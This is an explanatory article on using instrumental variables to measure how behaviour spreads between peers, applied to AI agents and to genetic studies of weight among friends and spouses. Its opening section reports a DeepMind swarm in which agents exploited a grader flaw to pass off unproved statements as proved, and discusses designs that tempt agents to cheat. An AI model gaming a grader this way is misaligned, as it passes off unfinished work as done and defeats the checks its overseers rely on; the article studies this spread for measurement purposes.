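# Instrumental variables for measuring how behaviour spreads between AI agents

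## Why similar behaviour does not prove spread, and what an instrument adds

An instrumental variable, or instrument, is a tool from economics and epidemiology for measuring the effect of one thing on another when nobody can assign the cause at random. It is a third variable that shifts the cause and has no other connection with the outcome, and the researcher checks whether the outcome moves with it. Researchers use instruments to study peers, for example to measure how much a person's weight, mood or schooling changes because a friend's does. The same question now arises for AI agents, meaning language models that run with instructions and tools, take actions and can read what other agents write. In network research, *ego* is the agent or person whose response the researcher measures, and *alter* is the peer who may have influenced ego. A peer effect, or spread, is the change in ego's behaviour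 that alter's behaviour causes.

### A cheat in a swarm of 100 agents

A 2026 run at Google DeepMind shows why peer effects are hard to measure. The team gave 71 mathematical conjectures to 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*). Each agent had its own persona and an isolated workspace, but the agents could talk on a bulletin board and by direct message, and they shared a library. Whenever a submission passed the automatic grader, the system put its source file in the library for every agent to study. The agents' instructions forbade cheating, but only the grader enforced the ban.

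After 57 minutes the swarm had solved 37 of the 71 problems without cheating. Then one agent, stuck on a proof, found a flaw in the grader that let it pass off unproved statements as proved. Within 27 minutes, no problems remained open. About 14% of the agents cheated, while about a quarter of the swarm began auditing, boycotting and filing complaints.

The timing supports the obvious explanation, that the exploit spread from agent to agent through the library. But the size of the peer effect depends on how many of the cheating agents would have found the flaw on their own, which can't be determined from the timeline. All 100 agents were copies of one model, working on the same problems against the same faulty grader. By the time the first agent cheated, the easier problems had probably been solved, so many agents may have got stuck and started to probe the grader at about the same time.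 Agents also chose what to read, and one already looking for a way round the grader had more reason to open a suspicious file than one halfway through a real proof.

Models that never communicate often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against the one third that random picking would give. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, and higher still between accurate ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found correlated errors in forecasting, with an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters.

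A much smaller correlation is enough to imitate spread. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims separately. Reading the verdicts from the models' internal activations, they found an error correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. They also give the formula that links correlation to joint error. If two agents each err at rate p and their errors correlate at ρ, both err together at the rate

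p² + ρ·p·(1 − p).

With p = 0.10 and ρ = 0.36, the probability that both agents err is 0.042, four times what it would be if their errors were independent. An observer would find that agents err 42% of the time when their partner errs and 6% when it does not, even though they have exchanged no messages. A wrong verdict on a quiz claim is very different from a grader exploit, and nobody has measured the corresponding correlation for exploits. It could well be higher for exact copies of one model.

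### Homophily, common causes and reflection

Researchers who study human networks have argued over the same ambiguity for decades. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates it with the parents' question of whether you would jump off a bridge if your friend did. Ian may jump because Joey's example moved him, which is spread. They may have become friends through a shared love of thrills that also leads both to jump, which is homophily, the tendency of similar people or agents to become connected. Or the bridge may be collapsing, which is a common cause. Stopping Joey from jumping would also stop Ian only in the first case.

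Homophily can bias estimates of contagion even when researchers cannot observe the shared trait that led people to form ties. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both were recently injured, and whose injuries then make them both gain weight. A researcher without their medical records sees only that one gained weight after the other, which looks like contagion. Language models may also form ties with similar models, and *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) examines which attributes influence those ties.

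Shalizi and Thomas argue that alter's past behaviour predicts ego's later behaviour whether or not alter has any influence. Alter's past behaviour carries information about alter's hidden trait. Because the two are connected, and similar agents tend to connect, alter's trait also carries information about ego's trait, which helps to produce ego's later behaviour. Controlling for ego's own past behaviour does not remove this association. Shalizi and Thomas therefore call homophily and contagion "generically confounded", meaning that observational data cannot separate them without strong assumptions or measurements of the hidden trait.

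They backed the argument with a simulation of 400 people in which a hidden trait drove both friendship and behaviour, and no one influenced anyone. Over 5,000 runs, the regression coefficient on a friend's earlier behaviour should have scattered evenly around zero, but it was negative in 4,010. The simulation also showed that a popular test for influence is unreliable. The test relies on the idea that if A names B as a friend but B does not name A, real influence should run mainly from B to A, whereas a shared environment should work equally in both directions. The coefficients showed that asymmetry in about 77% of the runs, even though there was no influence.

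*Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017) compares observational estimates with the results of a large Facebook experiment on whether people pass on links that their friends share. A naive comparison overstated the peer effect by 320%. Adjusting for demographics barely helped, but adjusting for users' earlier sharing of related material removed 91% of the bias, and a model with more than 3,700 past behaviours removed over 97%. These results are encouraging for AI agents, because their operators can log nearly everything they do. However, Eckles and Bakshy warn about rare or new behaviours, for which there is no history to adjust for, and a new exploit would have this problem.

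Suppose now that a researcher pairs agents at random and gives them unrelated tasks. Homophily and common causes are gone, but alter may be reading ego as well. The economist Charles Manski described this as the reflection problem in 1993, and *Empirical Challenges with Peers-of-Peers Instruments in the Linear-In-Means Model* (2026) stresses that it survives even when chance forms the groups. Let y₁ be ego's behaviour, y₂ alter's, b the effect of each on the other, and e₁ and e₂ everything else that moves them:

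y₁ = b·y₂ + e₁  
y₂ = b·y₁ + e₂

Solving the equations y₁ = b·y₂ + e₁ and y₂ = b·y₁ + e₂ gives y₂ = (e₂ + b·e₁) / (1 − b²). Alter's behaviour, y₂, therefore depends on e₁, the part of ego's behaviour that does not come from alter. If e₁ and e₂ are independent and have equal variance, regressing y₁ on y₂ gives 2b/(1 + b²) instead of b, so a true effect of 0.20 would be estimated as about 0.38.

A further problem arises in larger groups when each member responds to the group's average behaviour. That average depends on the members' average traits, so it is hard to tell from a regression whether a member is responding to what peers do or to what they are like. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (Athey and Imbens, 2016) summarises Manski as concluding that separating the two takes very strong assumptions, even in a linear model. *Who Matters to Whom?* (Tchuente, 2026) still starts from the need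 for variation that shifts the peers but does not directly shift the outcome.

Time stamps ease the reflection problem for AI agents because an agent cannot respond to a post that does not exist yet. But when an analyst averages behaviour over a week, influence in both directions falls into the same period. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), a study of the agent network Chirper.ai, cites both mutual influence and shocks that hit connected agents together as reasons for using an instrument. These are separate problems. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Peer Effect Estimation in the Presence of Simultaneous Feedback and Unobserved Confounders* that many methods built for hidden common causes do not address mutual influence.

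### What makes an instrument valid

Economists first encountered two-way causation in markets, where price affects the quantity sold and demand affects the price. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, illustrates a solution with 111 days of whiting sales at New York's Fulton fish market. In a plain regression, a 1% higher price goes with 0.54% less fish sold, but that figure mixes the behaviour of buyers and sellers. Storms at sea make fish harder to catch but give shoppers on land no particular reason to want less of it. Comparing stormy and fair days therefore isolates the buyers' response, which is a 1.08% drop in the quantity bought for a 1% rise in price, twice the plain estimate.

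The peer version needs an equivalent of the storm, something that directly affects alter but not ego. In a hypothetical experiment with 1,000 separate pairs of agents, a researcher picks half the pairs at random and adds a private line to alter's instructions that makes cheating more tempting. Alter finishes its task, and ego reads alter's work before doing its own. The private line can serve as an instrument only if it meets four conditions.

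*Relevance* requires that the nudge changes how often alters cheat. The researcher can check this directly.

*Independence* requires that the nudge is as good as random with respect to everything else that affects ego. Assigning the nudge by coin toss guarantees this. Sending it mainly to pairs with hard tasks would violate independence, because hard tasks may also push egos to cheat.

*Exclusion* requires that the nudge affects ego only through alter's cheating. It fails if alter quotes the line to ego, or if the line also makes alter's work sloppier and ego reacts to the sloppiness. Assigning the nudge at random does not prevent such failures, and the data can rarely show whether exclusion holds. Imbens calls it the most critical of the conditions and typically the most controversial. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used the random assignment of a prompt as an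 instrument for one agent's attempt to influence another, and reports that exclusion held only partly and that the failure inflated the estimate.

*Monotonicity* requires that the nudge makes no alter less likely to cheat. This could plausibly fail with AI agents. Some agents in the DeepMind swarm responded to cheating by policing it, and a tempting instruction might likewise make some alters warier. In a controlled test of seven models, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, showed each model a dissenting answer from another. Most models shifted strongly towards the dissenting answer, but in 7% to 15% of exchanges, depending on the task, the model held its first view more firmly.

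The arithmetic also assumes that the pairs stay separate. This assumption fails in a swarm with a shared library, where one nudged alter's cheat is visible to every ego, including those whose own alter received no nudge.

### The estimate, and whose effect it is

Suppose the invented experiment turns out like this:

| | Alters who cheat | Egos who cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Without the nudge | 10% | 12% |
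| With the nudge | 50% | 20% |
| Difference | 40 points | 8 points |

The 40 points are the first stage, the effect of the instrument on alter's behaviour. The 8 points are the reduced form, its effect on ego's behaviour by whatever route. If the only route runs through alter's cheating, then a rise of 40 points in alters' cheating produced a rise of 8 points in egos', and the effect of one on the other is the Wald ratio:

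reduced form / first stage = 0.08 / 0.40 = 0.20.

A cheating alter raises ego's chance of cheating by 20 percentage points. The naive comparison ignores the nudge and groups egos by whether their alters cheated. Of the egos with a cheating alter, 37% cheat, compared with 7% of the rest. This difference of 30 percentage points overstates the effect by half.

The excess comes from the 10% of pairs in which alter cheats with or without the nudge, perhaps because both agents face a visibly broken test. In those pairs, 57% of egos cheat. In another 40% of pairs, alter cheats only when nudged, and egos cheat at 7% after an honest alter and 27% after a cheating one. In the remaining 50%, alter never cheats and 7% of egos do. The naive comparison pools the 57% pairs with the 27% pairs and treats the whole gap as the effect of alter's example.

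Two-stage least squares reaches the same answer by regression. The first stage predicts alter's cheating from the nudge, which here gives 0.10 or 0.50. The second stage regresses ego's cheating on that prediction. Ego's cheating rises from 0.12 to 0.20 as the prediction rises by 0.40, so the slope is 0.20. The two methods give identical estimates when there is one instrument and no control variables. Regression is more useful when there are several instruments, or when the researcher wants to adjust for the task or the AI model. Reflection does not distort the estimate either. If alter and ego influence each other as in the two equations above, feedback multiplies the first stage and the reduced form by the same factor, 1/(1 − b²), which cancels in the ratio.

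The estimate of 0.20 applies only to the 40% of pairs in which alter cheats if nudged and stays honest otherwise. These alters are called compliers. Alters that cheat with or without the nudge are always-takers, and those that never cheat are never-takers. Defiers would cheat only without the nudge, and the monotonicity assumption rules them out. In the 10% of pairs with an always-taker, the nudge doesn't change alter's behaviour, so the experiment can't measure how much of the egos' 57% cheating rate is caused by alter.

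The complier group can be small. Imbens works through a trial in which a random set of doctors received letters urging them to vaccinate patients against flu. The letters raised the vaccination rate by 11.9 percentage points, so about 12% of the 2,861 patients were compliers, while 69% would have gone unvaccinated either way. The letters also reduced hospital visits by 1.5 points (the reduced form). Dividing this by 0.119 gives the effect of vaccination for compliers only, a reduction of about 12.5 points with a standard error of 9.

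Swanson and Hernán (2014), in *Think Globally, Act Globally*, objected that the average effect among compliers is a poor guide to policy because no one can say who the compliers are, and that monotonicity is implausible in many common settings. Imbens defends instruments as a second-best tool, comparing them to a trial that enrolled only men, which should report its result for men and admit the limitation. The objection is somewhat stronger for AI agents because their responses vary so much. Laustsen and colleagues found that the size of a shift depended more on the listening model than on the speaking one, so an estimate from one mix of egos may not apply to another. But researchers who study agents have a remedy that those who study people lack. They could run the same alter many times from the same starting point, with and without the nudge, and see how it responds.

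### Weak instruments

The Wald ratio divides by the first stage, so a small first stage magnifies any error in the numerator. Suppose the nudge directly raises egos' cheating by 3 percentage points, without going through the alters. With a first stage of 0.40, this direct effect adds 0.03/0.40, or 0.075, to the estimate. If the nudge moved only 5% of alters, it would add 0.03/0.05, or 0.60.

Chance also distorts the estimate when the instrument is weak. Researchers usually measure an instrument's strength with the first-stage F statistic. For a single instrument, this is the first-stage coefficient divided by its standard error, then squared. The invented nudge has an F of about 235 with 1,000 pairs and about 24 with 100. Under the customary rule, which *Weak Instrumental Variables* (2021) traces to Staiger and Stock in 1997, an F below 10 is a warning that two-stage least squares is biased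 and its confidence intervals are unreliable.

An F of 10 is too lenient a threshold. In *Valid t-ratio Inference for IV*, Lee, McCrary and colleagues (2020) calculated that a test with a true 5% error rate needs an F above 104.7 if researchers keep the usual cut-off of 1.96 for the t-ratio, the estimate divided by its standard error. With an F of 10, they would have to raise that cut-off to 3.43. About half of the apparently significant results in 57 economics papers failed under either correction, though their finer procedure, which adjusts the cut-off to the observed F, made many of them significant again. They recommend Anderson and Rubin's 1949 test, which stays accurate however weak the instrument is. When the question is whether there is any peer effect at all, this amounts to testing the reduced form. In the version of the experiment with 100 pairs, the 8-point estimate has a standard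 error of about 7, so the experiment could not rule out zero.

### Changing what alter does, or what ego sees

The private nudge changes alter's behaviour. Statisticians call the human version a peer encouragement design. *Peer Encouragement Designs in Causal Inference with Partial Interference* (Kang and Imbens, 2016) develops one for cases where researchers can encourage a behaviour but cannot enforce it. *Estimating Peer Effects in Networks with Peer Encouragement Designs* (Eckles, Kizilcec and Bakshy, 2016) uses such a design to study feedback between people online, and finds that some observational estimates were too high and others too low compared with the experimental ones. Privacy matters for exclusion, and *Estimating Network Effects Using Naturally Occurring Peer Notification Queue Counterfactuals* (2019) recommends phone and email notifications as encouragements partly because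 only the recipient sees them. Genes, which some researchers have used as instruments in studies of friends and spouses, also belong to this type because they affect what alter does without anyone's intervention.

Other instruments change whether ego sees what alter did, without changing what alter does. In the Facebook experiment that Eckles and Bakshy analysed, the news feed withheld every story about a friend sharing a link for a small random fraction of user-link pairs. The friends had shared the link in either case, so the two groups of users had equally like-minded friends and the same news to react to. Any difference in how often the groups shared the link therefore came from seeing the friend's post.

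Nudging alter measures the effect of its cheating on ego through every route, including messages, changed files and leaderboard scores, but the nudge must change the cheating without changing any other behaviour that ego might notice. Withholding alter's work from ego requires no change in alter and measures the effect of seeing a cheat that has already happened. This design fails if ego notices that something is missing, or if whatever replaces the work has its own effect on ego. If ego can also learn of the cheat another way, such as through a direct message, withholding the file only lowers the chance of exposure. The researcher then has to divide the effect on ego's behaviour by the change in exposure, which is the first stage, just as the nudge design divides by the change in alter's cheating.

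Researchers could use either design in a swarm like DeepMind's. The first would tempt a few randomly chosen agents to cheat, similar to experiments that plant a cheat in a team of coding agents. The second would only need a library that withheld random files from random agents. In the actual run, the system offered every accepted file to every agent, so the library itself created no such variation.

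## Genes as instruments for weight gain among friends and spouses

In 2007 Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler reported that obesity spreads between friends, siblings and spouses. They used data from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running medical study in Massachusetts whose participants had named friends and relatives as contacts. Critics replied that homophily and common causes could produce the same pattern. Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher showed that the same method also made acne, headaches and height appear to spread. *Estimating Peer Effects in Longitudinal Dyadic Data Using Instrumental Variables* (O'Malley, Elwert and colleagues, 2014), which Christakis co-wrote, proposed using the alter's genes as an instrument. It gives the conditions under which a gene is a valid instrument for a peer effect, and applies the method to body mass index (BMI), weight in kilograms divided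 by the square of height in metres.

### The appeal of genes

A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random. Epidemiologists use this randomness to study how weight, drinking and other traits affect health, a method called Mendelian randomisation. O'Malley and colleagues used one person's genes to study another person's weight. If a friend or spouse (the alter) carries a variant that adds weight, and weight spreads, the person they influence (the ego) should become slightly heavier too.

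Genes are fixed at conception, usually long before a friendship begins, so ego cannot have influenced alter's genes. Random inheritance makes carriers and non-carriers of a gene variant alike in most other respects, which supports independence. Friends cannot see each other's DNA, which supports exclusion. *Topics in social network analysis and network science* (2014) gives the example of a person with two risk variants of an obesity gene. Among people of the same BMI, whether someone carries those variants should make no difference to anyone else's weight.

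Ego may see the effects of alter's genes even though the genes themselves are invisible. Suppose a variant adds weight by making people hungrier. Ego might copy alter's large meals without responding to alter's weight, and the gene would then affect ego other than through alter's BMI. This is pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits, and here it violates the exclusion restriction.

### How studying friends creates a false association

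O'Malley and colleagues set out their assumptions in a causal diagram, in which each arrow stands for a direct effect. A person's BMI at one exam affects their own BMI at the next exam and may affect their friend's. This possible effect of alter's BMI on ego's later BMI is the peer effect. Each person's BMI also depends on hidden personal traits, such as metabolism and taste in food, and on surroundings the two people share, such as local restaurants. Arrows also run from both people's hidden traits to the tie between them, because those traits influence whether they become friends.

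Shared surroundings are an ordinary common cause of both friends' weight. The homophily bias that Shalizi and Thomas described comes from studying only pairs who are friends, because friendship depends on both people's hidden traits. Suppose half of all people have a taste for rich food, and people meet at random. Those who meet become friends 60% of the time if their tastes match and 20% of the time if they don't. Tastes then match in 50% of the pairs who meet, but in 75% of the pairs who become friends. Since rich food adds weight, heavier people tend to have heavier friends even if nobody influences anybody.

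A collider is a variable that two other variables cause, and selecting cases by a collider creates an association between its causes. A study of friends cannot avoid this selection because it includes only pairs who became friends. An instrument can avoid the resulting bias, but only if, among the pairs in the study, it is unrelated to the hidden traits that led to friendship.

### One fixed gene and one period

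In the simplest case, there are two exams, alter and ego are already friends at exam 0, and the researcher wants to estimate the effect of alter's BMI at exam 0 on ego's BMI at exam 1. The first theorem states that one fixed gene of alter's is a valid instrument for this. In the diagram, the gene directly affects only alter's BMI, so it can affect ego's later BMI only through alter's. The researcher may also control for ego's own genes, ego's BMI at exam 0 and the measured traits of both people to make the estimate more precise.

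The theorem doesn't require controlling for ego's genes, but doing so is wise in practice. Von Hinke, Leckie and Nicoletti (2019), in *The Use of Instrumental Variables in Peer Effects Models*, point out that any characteristic that shifts alter's outcome will normally shift ego's outcome too if ego has it. If friends resemble each other genetically, leaving out ego's genes attributes the effect of those genes to alter.

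Alter's genes had been affecting alter's weight for years before exam 0. In the diagram, that earlier, unrecorded weight is one of the hidden traits. If it influenced who became friends, the gene has a second path to ego and the theorem does not apply.

### Why a longer friendship needs more genes

Now add a third exam, and ask how alter's BMI at exam 1 affects ego's at exam 2. A fixed gene affected alter at exam 0 as well, and that earlier weight may already have influenced ego. Suppose one copy of a variant adds 0.4 BMI units to alter at both exam 0 and exam 1. Each extra unit in alter adds 0.10 to ego at the next exam, and ego keeps 80% of any gain until the exam after that. The variant then raises ego's BMI at exam 2 by

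0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.072.

Dividing by the first stage of 0.4 gives 0.18, almost double the true effect of 0.10. The excess comes from alter's influence in the earlier period, which the ratio includes in the later period's effect.

Trying to fix this by controlling for alter's BMI at exam 0 creates a new collider problem. Among alters of equal weight, less of the weight of those who carry the variant must come from other causes, such as rich food. Because friends tend to share tastes, carriers' friends also eat less rich food, which links the gene to ego's weight through diet. Controlling for ego's BMI at exam 1 creates the same problem, because alter's earlier weight partly caused it.

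The second theorem states that alter needs at least as many genetic variants as there are periods since the tie formed. The researcher then instruments alter's BMI in every period, including the periods of no interest. In the example, suppose a second variant adds 0.1 units at exam 0 and 0.4 at exam 1. It raises ego's BMI at exam 2 by 0.048. Writing *a* for the leftover effect of alter's BMI at exam 0 and *b* for the effect of alter's BMI at exam 1, the two variants give two equations:

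0.4*a* + 0.4*b* = 0.072  
0.1*a* + 0.4*b* = 0.048

The solution is *a* = 0.08 and *b* = 0.10, which recovers the true effect. This works only because the effects of the two variants follow different patterns over time. A variant that added 0.2 units at both exams would give the first equation multiplied by one half, which would add no information.

Research on single individuals suggests that such differences are hard to exploit. Morris, Heron and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretation of Mendelian randomization using a single measure of an exposure*, show that a genetic variant affects a trait throughout life, so an estimate based on weight at one age does not isolate the effect of weight at that age. Using several variants can help in principle. Tian and Burgess (2023), in *Estimation of time-varying causal effects with multivariable Mendelian randomization*, found in simulations that this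 method's estimates were close to the true effects when the trait affected the outcome only at the times it was measured. When the trait acted continuously, the method could estimate a negative effect for early life even though the true effect was positive throughout. Friends presumably influence each other between exams as well, so the second theorem is probably less useful in practice than it appears.

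### When people choose friends by weight

Fixed genes are not enough, however many are used, if BMI itself affects who becomes friends. In that case, a variant that makes alter heavier also affects who alter's friends are. If heavy people tend to befriend heavy people, alter's variant will predict ego's weight even if neither influences the other. O'Malley and colleagues prove that adding controls cannot remove this bias.

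Data on height show how large the resulting error can be. *Genetic evidence for assortative mating on alcohol consumption in the UK Biobank* (Howe, Lawson and colleagues, 2019) used fixed genes as instruments in 47,377 British couples. Each extra centimetre of height in one spouse was associated with an extra 0.19 cm in the other. An adult's height does not change because of a spouse's height, so the 0.19 reflects how people choose partners. In the same couples, each copy of a variant that raises drinking was associated with 3.99 more units of alcohol a week in the carrier and 1.06 more in the carrier's partner, an apparent effect of 0.26 per unit. Spouses also shared that variant slightly more often than expected by chance. Spouses cannot change each other's genes, so part of the resemblance must come from partner choice or ancestry.

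In *Partner choice, confounding and trait convergence all contribute to phenotypic partner similarity*, Sjaarda and Kutalik (2023) studied 51,664 couples and found similar gene-based estimates for weight (0.19) and height (0.21). If spouses' weights converged through influence, the estimate should grow with their years together. Sjaarda and Kutalik found no significant trend with time together among the 64 traits with a significant estimate, although they had to judge that time by how long the couple had lived at one address. A fixed-gene estimate of 0.19 is therefore poor evidence that weight spreads between spouses.

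### Gene effects that change with age

The third theorem uses the change in the gene's effect over time as the instrument, instead of the gene itself. Suppose carriers of a variant are 0.2 BMI units heavier than non-carriers at age 40 and 0.5 units heavier at 50. Carriers then gain an extra 0.3 units between those ages, and if weight spreads, their friends should gain extra weight too. The researcher controls for alter's genotype and alter's age, and uses only the combination of the two as the instrument. Any effect the gene had at the start of the friendship, including on whether the two became friends, stays the same for that pair and drops out of the comparison.

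This design does not need more genetic variants for longer friendships. It also works if people chose each other by weight or genes, as long as they did so before the study period. But alter's BMI during that period must not affect whether the tie lasts. *The "Unfriending" Problem* (2010) warns that when people drop friends who have become unlike them, the remaining pairs can appear to have influenced each other when they did not. O'Malley and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them suggesting that changes in BMI have little effect on whether friendships end.

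Other complications affect the two kinds of instrument differently. The table gives the main cases from their analysis, for a friendship with two periods.

| Complication | Fixed genes | Gene effects that vary with age |
|---|---|---|
| BMI at exam 0 affected the tie | No remedy | Harmless |
| BMI at exam 1, the cause under study, affected the tie | No remedy | No remedy |
| The gene also affects a measured trait | Control for the trait | Harmless |
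| The gene also affects a hidden trait behind the tie | No remedy | Harmless, unless that effect also varies with age in the period under study |
| Friends share ancestry | Compare each pair with itself over time | Compare each pair with itself over time |
| Shared surroundings change how the gene acts at exam 1 | Not applicable | No remedy |
| The gene's effect at exam 0 influences its effect at exam 1 | Not applicable | Control for the effect at exam 0 |

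Researchers dispute whether pleiotropy, where one gene affects several traits, undermines these instruments. Liu and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *Regression-based Negative Control of Homophily in Dyadic Peer Effect Analysis*, doubt that researchers can rule out genetic effects on the hidden traits behind friendship. Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021), in *Identification and Estimation of Causal Peer Effects Using Double Negative Controls*, object that any association between the instrument and those traits invalidates the instrument. This objection is decisive against fixed genes but weaker against the age-varying design, which tolerates such an association if it is constant. However, a gene's effect on weight may well change with age because its effect on appetite does. If ego copies alter's eating, alter's gene then affects ego's weight by a route other than alter's weight, which violates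 exclusion during the period under study.

Shared ancestry matters because both genes and ways of life vary between populations, which geneticists call population stratification. In a sample of people in Britain with European ancestry, Howe and colleagues found that each copy of the common version of their alcohol gene was associated with being born 24.6 km further north. Friends from the same community may therefore share both a variant and a diet. O'Malley and colleagues deal with this by using dyad fixed effects, which give each pair its own baseline, so the regression uses only changes within the pair. This removes any constant effect of ancestry. It also removes any constant effect of alter's genotype, so the gene can contribute only through effects that vary with age.

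The theorems are useful mathematics, and they hold if effects are linear and the same size for everyone and no pair influences another pair. They show that random inheritance is not enough to make a gene a valid instrument for a peer effect, and they identify which extra arrows in the causal diagram would invalidate it. They do not show that friendships in Framingham fit the diagram. The proofs would apply to anything with the same arrows. Among AI agents, a model's weights might correspond to a fixed gene, and regularly redrawn private instructions to gene expression that varies with age.

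### From the theorem to the Framingham data

O'Malley and colleagues applied the age-varying design to the Offspring Cohort of the Framingham study, using its first seven exams, which spanned 32 years. The cohort has 5,124 members, and genetic data were available for 3,462 people. Participants usually named one friend at each exam, and about half of the named friends were also in the study. Including spouses, there were 9,270 pairs.

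The instruments came from two genes with well-established links to obesity, FTO and MC4R. Each person has zero, one or two copies of the risk variant of each gene. Four indicators recorded these counts, and a fifth marked people with two copies of both risk variants. Multiplying the five indicators by alter's age gave five instruments for alter's BMI. The regressions included a fixed effect for each pair and controlled for sex, age, birth year, number of siblings, the distance between the two homes, the exam number and ego's own gene–age terms. They also controlled for smoking, partly because the genes might affect it.

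In the theorem's diagram, gene expression at each exam is a separate variable. The researchers did not measure expression but calculated a product of genotype and age, which is always the same for two alters with the same genotype and age. The design therefore works only if genotype and age have separate, additive effects on everything else that affects ego's weight. If the friends of carriers would have gained weight at a different rate for some other reason, the estimated peer effect includes that difference.

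The products are also closely related from one exam to the next, because exams came roughly every four years and each alter's age rose by about the same amount between them. Once the regression includes a fixed effect for each pair, the product at one exam almost determines the product at the next. This brings back the problem with fixed genes, since the instrument for alter's recent BMI also predicts alter's earlier BMI, which may already have influenced ego. Controlling for the earlier product blocks that path but leaves very little variation in the later one. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* makes the related criticism that highly collinear gene–age terms cannot serve as different instruments for different times.

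### What the estimates support

The results depend heavily on that control. In the table, F is the first-stage F-statistic, and the estimate is the change in ego's BMI for each extra unit of alter's BMI at the previous exam.

| Pair | Control for alter's earlier gene–age terms | Control for ego's earlier BMI | F | Estimate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | No | No | 2.15 | 0.888 (0.063 to 1.713) |
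| Friends | No | Yes | 1.73 | 0.874 (−0.031 to 1.779) |
| Friends | Yes | No | 1.18 | 0.133 (−0.796 to 1.062) |
| Friends | Yes | Yes | 1.14 | −0.003 (−0.911 to 0.906) |
| Spouses | No | No | 4.06 | 0.099 (−0.324 to 0.522) |
| Spouses | No | Yes | 4.35 | 0.101 (−0.287 to 0.488) |
| Spouses | Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.102 (−1.855 to 1.652) |
| Spouses | Yes | Yes | 0.18 | 0.906 (−1.832 to 3.643) |

Only the first of the eight estimates is statistically significant, and all eight rely on weak instruments. O'Malley and colleagues compare F with a Cragg–Donald critical value of about 6.7, and F is well below that for every estimate. In the standard tables, an F above the critical value keeps the bias of two-stage least squares below about a fifth of the bias of an ordinary regression. With five instruments and a large sample, even rejecting the hypothesis that the instruments have no effect on alter's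 BMI at the 5% level requires an F above about 2.2. The main estimate for friends has an F of 2.15, slightly below that threshold.

The interval from 0.063 to 1.713 therefore isn't reliable. It excludes zero, with a t-ratio of about 2.1, but the usual way of calculating it is inaccurate when the first stage is this weak. Bias towards the ordinary regression estimate cannot explain the large result, because that estimate was −0.011 for friends, so the bias would make the result smaller. The large result could be due to chance, or to a failure of exclusion magnified by the small first stage.

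The size of the estimate is another reason for doubt. For two friends who are both 1.75 metres tall, an estimate of 0.888 means that an extra 3.1 kg in one adds about 2.7 kg to the other by the next exam. If the influence ran equally in both directions, and each person also kept more than about 11% of their own gain until the next exam, a gain that both friends shared would grow at every exam without limit. People usually keep far more than that, so an effect of this size could hold only in one direction or for a short time.

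Controlling for alter's earlier gene–age terms lowers the friend estimate from 0.888 to 0.133, and adding ego's earlier BMI lowers it to −0.003. Both intervals are wide and contain 0.888, so these results do not refute the larger estimate. They do show that the one significant finding depends on assuming that the gene's earlier effects do not carry over. For spouses, controlling for alter's earlier gene–age terms cuts F from 4.06 to 0.27, as one would expect if consecutive terms are nearly the same. O'Malley and colleagues call the absence of carry-over crucial to estimation with these data. Their abstract says that the results suggest a positive peer effect between friends, which is more than the table supports.

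The spouse estimate of 0.099 has a stronger but still weak first stage. Taken at face value, its interval is consistent with a substantial positive effect, a substantial negative effect or no effect. The ordinary regression gave a much narrower range for spouses, 0.039 to 0.094, but it does not control for hidden causes that change over time, such as a shift in what a household eats.

*Genetic markers as instrumental variables* used FTO and MC4R directly, as fixed genes, in samples of about 4,000 to 4,800 children and obtained an F-statistic of 22 to 25, while a genetic risk score combining more variants exceeded 90. Most of this strength disappears when the instrument is only the change in a gene's effect with age. *A multilevel linear mixed model of the association between candidate genes* puts the full effect of common variants in or near these genes at 0.2 to 0.4 BMI units per copy. If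 that effect changed by 0.1 units over the study and the peer effect were 0.10, ego's BMI would change by 0.01 units, or about 30 grams for someone 1.75 metres tall.

The change with age may also differ between populations. O'Malley and colleagues found a clear age pattern for FTO in Framingham. But Jacobsson, Risérus and colleagues (2009), in *The common FTO variant rs9939609 is not associated with BMI*, followed 1,153 Swedish men born in 1920–1924 for 32 years and found no association between an FTO variant and BMI. A study of another population would have to establish the first stage again.

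Liu and Tchetgen Tchetgen reanalysed 4,849 Framingham pairs, including siblings, without using genes as instruments. Before they adjusted for homophily, having an obese alter was associated with a BMI 0.24 units higher in ego at the next exam. They then used alter's BMI at that later exam as a negative control. It should have no effect on ego's BMI at the same exam, so an association between the two can reveal homophily. After this adjustment, no peer effect remained statistically significant. A reviewer pointed out that alter's later BMI is not a valid negative control if the two people influence each other between exams. The result gives no support to an effect anywhere near 0.888, though it does not prove that weight never spreads.

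## Genetic scores of siblings, schoolmates and roommates

The Framingham analysis had two weaknesses: its genes barely moved alter's weight, and its friends had chosen each other. Later studies replaced single genes with genetic scores, which sum many variants, and friends with peers whom people do not choose, such as siblings, schoolmates in the same grade and assigned roommates. A genetic score for BMI has the form

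score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ,

where each x is the number of copies (zero, one or two) that a person carries of a weight-raising variant, and each w is the weight given to that variant. Researchers take the variants from genome-wide association studies, which test variants across the whole genome for a link to a trait in hundreds of thousands of people. The simplest scores set every weight to 1 and just count.

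Most of this work uses Add Health, a survey that has followed Americans who were in grades 7 to 12 in 1994–95. *Association of a genetic risk score with BMI along the life-cycle* reports that in this survey, a genetic risk score one standard deviation higher is associated with a BMI 4.2% higher at ages 15–16 and 5.7% higher at about age 28. For an average teenager, 4.2% is about one BMI unit, several times the effect of one copy of the FTO risk variant.

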